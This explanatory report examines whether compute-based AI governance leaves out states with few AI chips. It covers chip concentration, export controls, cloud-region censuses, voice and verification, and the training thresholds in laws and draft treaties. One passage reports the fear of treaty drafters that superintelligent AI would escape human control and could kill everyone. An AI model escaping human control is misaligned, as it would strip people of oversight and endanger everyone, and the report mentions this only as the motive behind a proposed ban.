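# Does compute-based AI governance exclude states without significant compute?

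## Compute-based governance and the states that have little compute

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Compute-based governance means governing AI by measuring, restricting or monitoring that power. The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and researchers have since drafted international agreements that rely on counting chips and monitoring their use. Most of those chips are in a few countries. The states that have them would do most of the governing under such arrangements. It is unclear whether other states would get a say in the rules, a dependable way to obtain chips or models, a way to check that everyone else complies, or none of these.

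### What compute is and why governments took it up

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers. A developer trains it by repeatedly feeding it data, measuring its errors and adjusting the numbers to reduce those errors. Running the finished model on a new question is called inference. Training and inference both consist of simple arithmetic on an enormous scale, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

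AI computing power is usually compared with that of the H100, an AI chip that the US company Nvidia launched in 2022–23. It performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore take one H100 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 3,200 years. Fifty thousand H100s could finish it in 23 days if every chip ran at full speed, but in practice none does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak speeds, and cautions that real performance varies with the task.

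*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues that compute is a useful lever for governing AI because chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are information that is easy to copy and hard to withhold. A seller can refuse to supply chips, and officials can count them and report the total. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in one place and draws so much electricity that it is hard to hide. The supply chain also depends on a few firms. According to the paper, these properties let a government see who is developing advanced AI and influence which systems get built, when and by whom. The paper calls this influence "allocation". Allocation matters most to states without chips, because a government that can allocate compute can also exclude them.

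A few companies dominate several stages of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia holds between 70% and 95% of the market for AI chips, according to the *Compute* chapter of the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of these chips, and that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. The leading designers of memory chips are Micron in the United States and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. A government with authority over one of these firms can delay or block supplies to everyone further down the chain.

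Governments and researchers have three main instruments in view:

- A **compute threshold** is an amount of compute above which a rule starts to apply, such as a duty to report a training run or a ban on it. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, the ceilings for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.
- A **chip export control** is a law that requires a government licence to sell or transfer AI chips to certain places or users.
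- **Hardware verification** means checking compliance with an AI rule by locating chips and observing what they do.

*The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime in which states ban training above a compute threshold, hardware monitoring confirms that nobody is using chips for it, and international checks give each state confidence that its rivals are complying. If merely running a model ever became catastrophically dangerous, the monitoring would also have to cover small clusters of chips, and therefore many more countries.

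### The first census, October 2023

Lehdonvirta and colleagues, a group based mainly at the University of Oxford, were the first to map where chips for rent are located. They were interested in jurisdiction, because a state's legal authority is strongest over things in its own territory. A government with no AI developers to regulate, and a market too small to influence foreign ones, might still regulate AI through a data centre within its borders, for example by requiring an audit of algorithms and data before a training run begins. By this reasoning, compute governance could strengthen small states that have some compute.

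In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers, companies that rent out computing over the internet: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. They listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres in one area, and noted which of five Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI) a customer could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, but only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of these GPUs. China had 27 of the 101, the United States had 22, and the other 28 countries had 52 between them. The American regions had the better chips. Of the nine regions that offered the H100, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

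The paper sorted all the other countries into three groups. The "Compute North" is the 15 countries where customers could rent an H100 or its 2020 predecessor, the A100, chips suited to training models. India was the only one of the 15 from the Global South. The "Compute South" is 13 countries that offered nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, which may be too slow for training but is adequate for inference. A government there can decide which AI systems run on local machines but has little influence over how anyone develops them. The "Compute Desert" is every remaining country, including some rich states and all the low-income ones, and had no public cloud GPUs at all.

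Export controls explain why China has older chips, but not why Brazil and Thailand do. The ten experts interviewed for the study gave other reasons. Few customers train large models, so providers prefer a few very large sites to many medium-sized ones, and developers abroad can send training jobs to American data centres with little loss of speed. Distance matters more for inference, since a voice assistant responds more slowly when the server is far away, which may be why older chips are more widely spread. If scale and habit are the cause, time alone will not make the distribution of chips more even.

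The method has acknowledged limitations. It counts regions rather than chips, so a site with a few hundred GPUs weighs as much as one with tens of thousands. Providers keep the quantities secret, but interviewees expected American regions to be larger, so better data would probably have shown a wider gap between the United States and other countries. The count also omits private clusters such as Meta's, Google's custom chips (TPUs), and publicly owned supercomputers. Finland, for example, falls into the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

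### The map since then

That census is now out of date. The same researchers repeated it with data from the end of 2024 and added three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported the new totals.

| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers examined | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with such regions | 30 | 33 |
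| Such regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Such regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| Such regions in the European Union | 11 | 27 |

Of the 33 countries, 24 had chips suited to training. The American and Chinese share of regions fell from almost half to 36%, though the comparison is loose because the later sample is larger. Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a GPU region in 2023, but only Brazil has one in the later count. The other three had offered only V100s, and these seven-year-old chips most likely dropped out because providers retired them or the researchers stopped counting them. South Africa is the only African country that appears.

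Estimates of computing power show far more concentration than counts of regions do. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and domestic production up to autumn 2026, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving some 18% for all other countries. Electrical capacity is similarly concentrated. According to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026), the United States had 9.2 of the 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity identified in 2024, or 67%. If companies follow their published building plans, three countries would hold 81% of capacity in 2030 and ten would hold 93%.

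Africa and Latin America together have 3% of global AI compute, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) counts more than 140 data centres in Africa, but most are in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, and few hold many AI chips. Unreliable electricity is a large part of the reason. Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, and companies build where the supply is steady.

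### Hosting, owning, renting and supplying

A country can be connected to compute in several ways, and it may rank high on one and low on another.

A data centre's host state is the state whose territory it stands on, whoever owns the building or the chips. The host government has its ordinary territorial powers over the data centre, but other states may also have claims. International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, and under the US Cloud Act of 2018 American police can demand data that an American firm holds in any country.

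Ownership is more concentrated than hosting. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million H100s. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which in Epoch's median estimate came to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all compute in China.

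Foreign companies often operate a country's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing power. Companies from the host country operated 11% by value. The researchers could not identify the operators of another 36%, so all these shares are uncertain. The Oxford data, which Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur reported in the *New York Times* in 2025 (reprinted in the *NZ Herald*), show a similar pattern. American firms ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese firms 39 and European firms six. Of the 84 regions outside the United States and China, European firms ran at most six, so American and Chinese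 firms ran at least 78.

Many governments now fund or encourage "sovereign AI", meaning domestic compute built to serve national interests. Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but Epoch AI finds that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

Most users rent their compute, including leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which get almost all of theirs from cloud providers. Renting is harder for a small firm far from the data centres. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents outside the continent, and its staff concentrate their work in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and the connection is faster. Cost also matters, and the World Bank gives a price of $98 an hour for an H100-powered virtual machine from Amazon. The United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud exports, so customers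 who rent are usually exposed to American law and trade policy.

Supplying parts is a fourth kind of connection, and the countries that do it are often not the ones with the compute. The clearest case is Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, yet in the 2023 census it had a single GPU region with V100s and was classed in the Compute South. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) splits the supply chain into 137 elements, from materials such as helium to data centre capacity, and records who takes part in each across 47 countries and territories. Firms headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one is supplied from Swiss territory. Vietnam's own firms supply one, while four are supplied from its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a headquarters nor a factory proves government control. Many countries in South America, Africa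 and Southeast Asia take part in few elements, whether through their own firms or on their territory.

### Which states count as low-compute

A low-compute state is one whose territory and firms hold too little compute to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The line between these states and others is blurred for several reasons.

The compute needed to train a frontier model keeps rising. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubles about every six months. At that pace, a cluster just large enough for this year's largest training run could handle only a quarter of next year's. India's government funds a public pool of about 18,000 GPUs. If all of them were H100s running one job at full speed, they would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months, or in about six months at a more realistic third of full speed.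 But start-ups, researchers and universities share the pool, and it amounts to less than a thousandth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch's figures imply for the world at the end of 2025.

Wealthy states can also lack significant compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) describes the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, as marginal in AI supercomputing. They have allies, money and large markets to fall back on, so a lack of compute harms them less than it harms a poor country.

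Foreign ownership also makes it harder to say which states lack compute. Under a literal reading of the definition, a state no longer counts as low-compute once a foreign company builds a big enough data centre there, even if local firms have no right to use its chips. Conversely, remote access gives firms compute that their own country does not host. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company, spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. He estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. China is not a low-compute state, but firms in countries that host no compute can also rent it remotely.

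Low-income countries clearly have little compute. They have 9% of the world's people but, in the World Bank's rounded figures, 0% of its compute capacity, and they buy almost none of the cloud computing that the United States exports.

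## Four ways a state can be left out

A government with little compute may have any of four complaints. It may have no say over a chip rule, its universities may be unable to buy chips, it may be unable to tell whether the large AI powers are keeping their promises, or nobody may want a promise from it. These complaints have different causes and remedies, and a state can have grounds for one without the others.

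### Voice, access, checking and duties

Voice is a share in making, changing and applying the rules. Its most familiar form is a vote, but Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* lists others, such as the right to speak in a council or at the United Nations. It also describes a weaker, passive form, in which the law requires decision makers to review how their decision affects other people. A state has voice over a compute rule if it is entitled to use one of these channels and the channel leads to the body that makes the binding decision. Developing countries often don't meet the second condition. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a Fudan University study, finds that they have the most influence in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the least in export control arrangements and bilateral technology deals, which are.

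Access is the ability to obtain chips, rented compute or AI models on predictable terms. A fair test is whether a ministry or university could commit to a three-year budget that depends on the supply. A state has only limited access if it can buy chips today but could lose that supply when a foreign government changes its export rules.

The means to check is the ability to get evidence that would reveal a serious violation by another state soon enough to respond. A government might gather the evidence itself or rely on an international inspectorate. It can have this evidence without having voice. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of verification infrastructure that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". For example, a government might receive inspection reports but have no influence over whom the inspectors visit. Checking also depends partly on access. In *Compute as Power*,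 her account of a meeting at Duke University, Connerly (2026) notes that governments without affordable compute cannot test or audit AI systems.

A state is included as a duty-bearer if an agreement obliges it, in its own name, to do something that others care about, and if the others owe it something in return. It might have to report its chip stocks, license its data centres or forbid a training run. The model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In exchange, the nuclear powers commit to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. A state can benefit from taking on duties because it can bargain with a promise that others need.

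### Exemption, wording and cause

Most compute thresholds are far higher than any firm in a low-compute state could reach when training a model, so the government there would have nothing to enforce. A small ministry may welcome this exemption because it avoids paperwork. Cai and Guan observe that the pressing AI questions for most developing countries are crop warnings, public health, schooling and digital identity, not catastrophic risks from frontier models.

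Exempting a state from a duty excludes it when the duty comes with a benefit. If only states that report training runs may sit on the committee that sets the threshold, a state with nothing to report has no say in setting it. If inspectors share their findings only with the states they inspect, an exempt state cannot check whether others are complying. A ban on training above a ceiling is different because it applies to everyone. It doesn't constrain a low-compute state today, but it rules out training that the state might have wanted to do later.

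Some exclusion is written into a rule. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for sending advanced chips to five named countries, including Brazil. Anyone can see who is on the list, and the agency can amend it. Exclusion that no rule states is harder to see and to undo. Cai and Guan point out that much technical rule-writing happens in standards bodies such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union, where developing countries lack the technical capacity to take a full part. A ministry with no engineers to read the drafts is left out even if no rule bars it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, similarly describe how the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence worldwide, although most countries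 of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania had no part in writing them.

States can also lack things for reasons other than governance. One way to find the cause is to ask whether a state would have what it lacks if the rule were removed. Kenya would not have many more chips without the American licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the requirement covers three groups of countries that the United States treats as security concerns, plus five named countries. Kenya is not among them. Cai and Guan call the first barrier to AI governance infrastructural (electricity included) rather than legal, and they put internet use at about 35% in Kenya, against 93% in high-income countries.

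This test fails when a state faces two obstacles at once. South Sudan is under an American arms embargo, so it falls within the licence requirement, and it also has very little electricity. Lifting the requirement alone would bring it no data centres, and neither would building power stations alone. Under the test, neither obstacle would count as a barrier, although both are.

### Six states

No international treaty on compute is in force, so the entries below describe each state's position under the rules of December 2026, mainly American export controls. The entries are judgements, and those in the column on checking are the least certain.

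| State | Voice | Access | Means to check others | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, through the EU and its own export licences | Yes | Partial, through ASML's sales | Yes |
| Taiwan | Leverage, but no UN seat | Yes | Partial, through TSMC's output | Yes, some of them written in Washington |
| United Arab Emirates | By bargaining with Washington | Yes, for the government and approved firms | Only on its own soil | Yes, promises to the United States |
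| Brazil | At the UN, G20 and BRICS, but not over US licences | Restricted for firms that are not American | Only on its own soil | Few |
| Kenya | At the UN and African Union | No legal bar, but little money or power | No | None |
| Fiji | At the UN and Pacific Islands Forum | No legal bar, but a tiny market | No | None |

No Dutch or Taiwanese firm trains frontier models, but both places have leverage because the chip industry depends on ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. The Dutch government decides which of ASML's most advanced machines may leave the country, and it votes on EU law. Taiwan perhaps has more leverage but less formal say in the rules. It is not a member of the UN, so a UN treaty with one vote per member would leave it out unless the drafters made special provision. The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, which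 gives TSMC duties under a rule that Taiwan did not make. Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips, but it relies on the United States for its security and could hardly carry out the threat.

The United Arab Emirates has privileged access to AI chips but no seat in the multilateral regimes where supplier states agree on export controls. In May 2025 its president and the American president unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. Since July 2026 the UAE government and approved companies, including the Emirati firm G42 and the American firms Amazon and xAI, have been able to obtain AI chips without a licence. According to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*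 (2026), the UAE is the only country in its favoured group outside the multilateral regimes. The exemption covers only approved recipients, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains, and Washington keeps the list of them.

Permission does not guarantee compute either. In September 2026 the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus because of the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). War is a cause of lost compute separate from governance and poverty.

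Brazil hosts a growing number of data centres, but this does not give Brazilian firms access to chips. The American licence requirement exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the sales, so Amazon can send chips to a site in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor there needs one. Brazil is active in the G20, the BRICS group and the UN, and Cai and Guan count it among the states that shape rules rather than only receive them. None of those forums decides American licences. The rule is already in force, and Brazil's formal route to the agency that issues the licences is a public comment period open to anyone until 19 January 2027.

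Kenya and Fiji look alike in the table, but their prospects differ. Kenya has a national AI strategy and a pending bill that would license AI and robotics work. With more capital and electricity it could host a sizeable cluster, which Fiji probably never will. For a Pacific island state, access realistically means rented compute and models on lasting terms. Such states also rely heavily on rules drafted by UNESCO or regional organisations, and Cai and Guan find that whether anyone listens to these states depends on the current agenda and on outside advocates.

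### A vote without chips, or chips without a vote

A treaty on frontier AI could give a state such as Kenya a say in the rules without giving it compute, or compute without a say. Suppose Treaty A gives every state one vote on the training ceiling, the inspection rules and all later amendments, but gives no state any chips. Treaty B gives every state a fixed amount of compute each year, but leaves all decisions to the few states that own most of the world's chips.

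Cai and Guan's answer would be treaty A. They argue that inclusion depends on capability rather than "seats at the table", because it is easy to collect developing countries' signatures but hard to enable those countries to evaluate models and obtain compute. Under treaty A, Kenyan officials would vote on inspection findings they could not assess. Under treaty B, they could build that capacity, but the chip owners could cut Kenya's allocation the following year without asking. Connerly raises the same worry about compute pools shared between countries, where the largest contributors can dictate who gets what if the members do not agree on allocation rules.

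An advantage of treaty A is that members can sometimes use their votes to get access to chips. A majority could amend the treaty to make the owners share their compute. But the owners could then withdraw, and a compute treaty without them would govern very little. The majority can therefore gain roughly as much as it can demand without making the owners leave.

Which treaty is better also depends on the state. Fiji could make little use of a large allocation and might prefer a vote on how much risk others may take. A Brazilian firm that cannot get chips would probably choose treaty B.

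Both treaties exclude Kenya, but from different things. Whether a treaty excludes a state depends on what the state might be excluded from, so two people can agree on every clause of treaty A and still disagree about whether it excludes anyone. A gain of one kind therefore does not undo a loss of another. Kenya might accept chips in exchange for having no vote, but it would still be excluded from voting.

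### Who ought to have a say

Whether a state should have a voice is a separate question from whether it has one. Democratic theorists often start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray trace it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Its modern form comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but doubted it almost at once. A friend in Latin America had told him, half-seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. A Brazilian data centre company could make the same argument today about the office that grants chip licences.

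The main difficulty with the all-affected principle is that nearly everyone is affected by nearly everything. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. The article *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that his is the only coherent reading, and that on this reading the principle cannot do what it was originally meant to do, which is to determine who should decide what. AI is an awkward case because it affects everyone, as Erman and Furendal (2025) observe in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

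Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, instead narrows the principle. He argues that people have a claim to be included in a decision only when it affects their essential interests, meaning their chance to develop their abilities and govern their own lives. The claim grows with the size of the effect, and influence can take forms other than a vote. This rules out claims based on trivial effects, such as missing a film because the cinema is full. It rules out far fewer claims about frontier AI, where a catastrophe could cross any border. Here the principle supports a very wide claim to be heard on how much risk to allow, and a more limited one on individual chip licences.

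A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom a government can coerce. Warren objects that it ignores harm done across borders. Even this stricter principle would give some people outside the United States a say, because the November 2026 rule binds data centres and chip factories abroad. A Taiwanese manufacturer could invoke the principle, but Kenya and Fiji could not, because no compute rule binds them. An exempt state must therefore base its claim to a say on how AI affects its people.

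Neither principle leads directly to one state, one vote. Warren counts individuals, and if Fiji and Brazil had one vote each, a Fijian would have more than 200 times the weight of a Brazilian. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses whether people who are more affected by a decision should get more votes. This might not help low-compute states, because a training ceiling would cost the countries with frontier developers the most. Those countries could then get extra votes, unless the risk of catastrophe counted for more than lost business.

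## Compute thresholds and who they bind

A compute threshold divides AI models by how much computation was used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Most regulators would rather divide models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP. Training compute is therefore a proxy for danger, and anyone drafting a law or proposal has to decide how much weight to give it.

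### Thresholds already in law

The best-known threshold is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build products on, and it sets stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can try to rebut this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk.

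A developer whose model falls in the tier must notify the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without delay, according to EUbusiness. The developer must then evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

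*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) describes two thresholds higher than the European one. South Korea set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP in a January 2026 decree, but a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of risk severity for the rules to apply. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model, and it requires developers above a certain revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and well below the other two.

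Epoch has also listed the models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The list runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models from 12 developers.

| Developer's home country | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| China | 4 | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu |
| France | 2 | Mistral |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Aramco |

These counts are approximate. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so Epoch often infers it from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might be over the threshold. Saudi Arabia is only narrowly on the list, since Epoch puts Aramco's model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only two models, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, have a numerical estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP, and both are American.

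Newer data show the same concentration, although they measure different things. In a chart on Dror Poleg's website, which uses Epoch's data up to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated training compute for frontier models. Among "notable" models of any size released in 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

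A threshold can bind firms outside the jurisdiction that set it. Most developers on Epoch's list are American, yet the EU's duties apply to them when they put their models on the European market. A state with a small market gets much less from the same rule. Kenya could copy the 10²⁵ figure into its own law, but an American developer would lose little by leaving the Kenyan market, and Kenyan officials have no authority to inspect a training run abroad.

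People in states without significant compute may still benefit from the European rule, though Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about this. One view is that developers build the safety measures into the model itself and release the European version everywhere, because a separate version for each market would cost too much. The opposing view is that the model is the same everywhere and only the paperwork differs, so a developer can give European customers full risk assessments and everyone else the minimum that local law requires. The second view seems right about documents and disclosure, while the first is more plausible for the few duties that would force a developer to change the model.

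### The limits in proposed agreements

Drafters of international agreements use thresholds more strictly, as ceilings that governments promise to enforce. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU*, only four give figures. The other four focus mainly on verification methods and leave the level open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the lowest limits. The other three that give figures, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

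Three of the four also limit the speed of a cluster in FLOP per second. The table converts those speeds into H100s, counting each as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring for training above | Ban on clusters above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – | – |
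| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

Limits on computing speed affect much smaller actors than limits on training compute do. Miotti and colleagues would ban only training runs above a hundred times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but they would also require a licence for a cluster of 100 H100s. A university might own such a cluster, which would need more than six years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

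The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of the four, so it is the best guide to what a state with few chips might have to accept. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every intellectual task, would escape human control and could kill everyone. They want a coalition led by the United States and China, which would at first be the only members of its governing council, to stop anyone building it. Every member state would enforce these limits on its own territory:

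- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to continue training a model that existed before the agreement.
- A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval in advance. The state must submit the code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must each approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
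- A run below 10²² FLOP needs no permission.
- Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared site open to inspection.

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling by mid-2025. One is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which they put at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers have published many of these models for anyone to download, and no treaty could withdraw them, which is why there is a separate limit on continued training. The drafters set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms.

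The draft sets the limit at 16 H100s partly because individuals seldom own that many. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Institutions easily reach that number, and three standard servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, exceed it. Spreading chips across buildings and linking them with a fast network would not avoid the limit, because the draft counts linked chips together. It also counts their memory.

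Even governments of states with only small clusters would have obligations. A member state would have to find and register every cluster over the limit within 120 days, update the register every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before any AI chips were moved. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners, but smaller clusters might have to move to a larger monitored site, and their owners would then use them remotely. A state with no large data centre might have to build one, or declare each server room separately and admit inspectors to all of them.

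Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come under the rules in the first 10 days, sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones after that. This would give states with little compute more time to prepare, but it would also give states more time to hide chips.

### How long a training run takes

A short calculation gives the smallest cluster that could plausibly break each limit:

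days = threshold ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of time in use × 86,400)

If each H100 performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and is in use half the time, sixteen of them perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 86,400 (the number of seconds in a day), or about 6.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day. At that rate, they reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ in about four years. The third row of the table assumes, generously, that all 18,000 GPUs in India's public pool are H100s working on one job.

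| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 weeks | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 6 hours | 3 weeks | 8 months | 6 years | 63 years |
| 18,000 H100s | 19 minutes | 31 hours | 13 days | 4 months | 3.5 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days | 3 weeks | 8 months |

Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years for 16 H100s, about half as long, because they assume the developer uses a less precise number format in which the chip works twice as fast.

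A threshold of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP would impose no duties in practice on most governments. A threshold of 10²⁵ begins to affect countries with a national computing pool or one large commercial site. A threshold of 10²² affects almost every country, because any university or company with half a million dollars' worth of chips could reach it in two weeks, giving its government reporting and prevention duties.

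A state can be affected without hosting a cluster. Qhala, the Kenyan start-up that rents compute outside Africa, could rent 1,000 H100s and pass 10²² FLOP within a working day. Under the draft, it would need approval from the American and Chinese inspectors at the site it rented from.

The effect on such a firm depends on what it wants to do. The draft lets people keep running existing models and allows special permission for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Most crop-warning or public-health projects in developing countries could probably continue, since they adapt existing models or train small ones. The restrictions would affect a government or firm that wanted to train its own general-purpose model, for instance in a national language. It would need the consent of two foreign powers to train above 10²² FLOP, and it could not train above 10²⁴ FLOP at all.

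### Why the limits may have to fall

A fixed number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year, because researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a ceiling meant to hold capability constant would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The cluster limit would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model.

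The threefold figure is an average, and progress can come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A jump like that could make a treaty's limits obsolete before its members had time to amend them.

Two other trends have a similar effect, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Newer chips fit the same compute into smaller buildings, and new training methods can spread a run over chips that are far apart. Both trends increase the number of actors who could break a given limit and make the remaining sites harder to find. The paper concludes that the search for hidden chips would fail before the monitoring of known ones.

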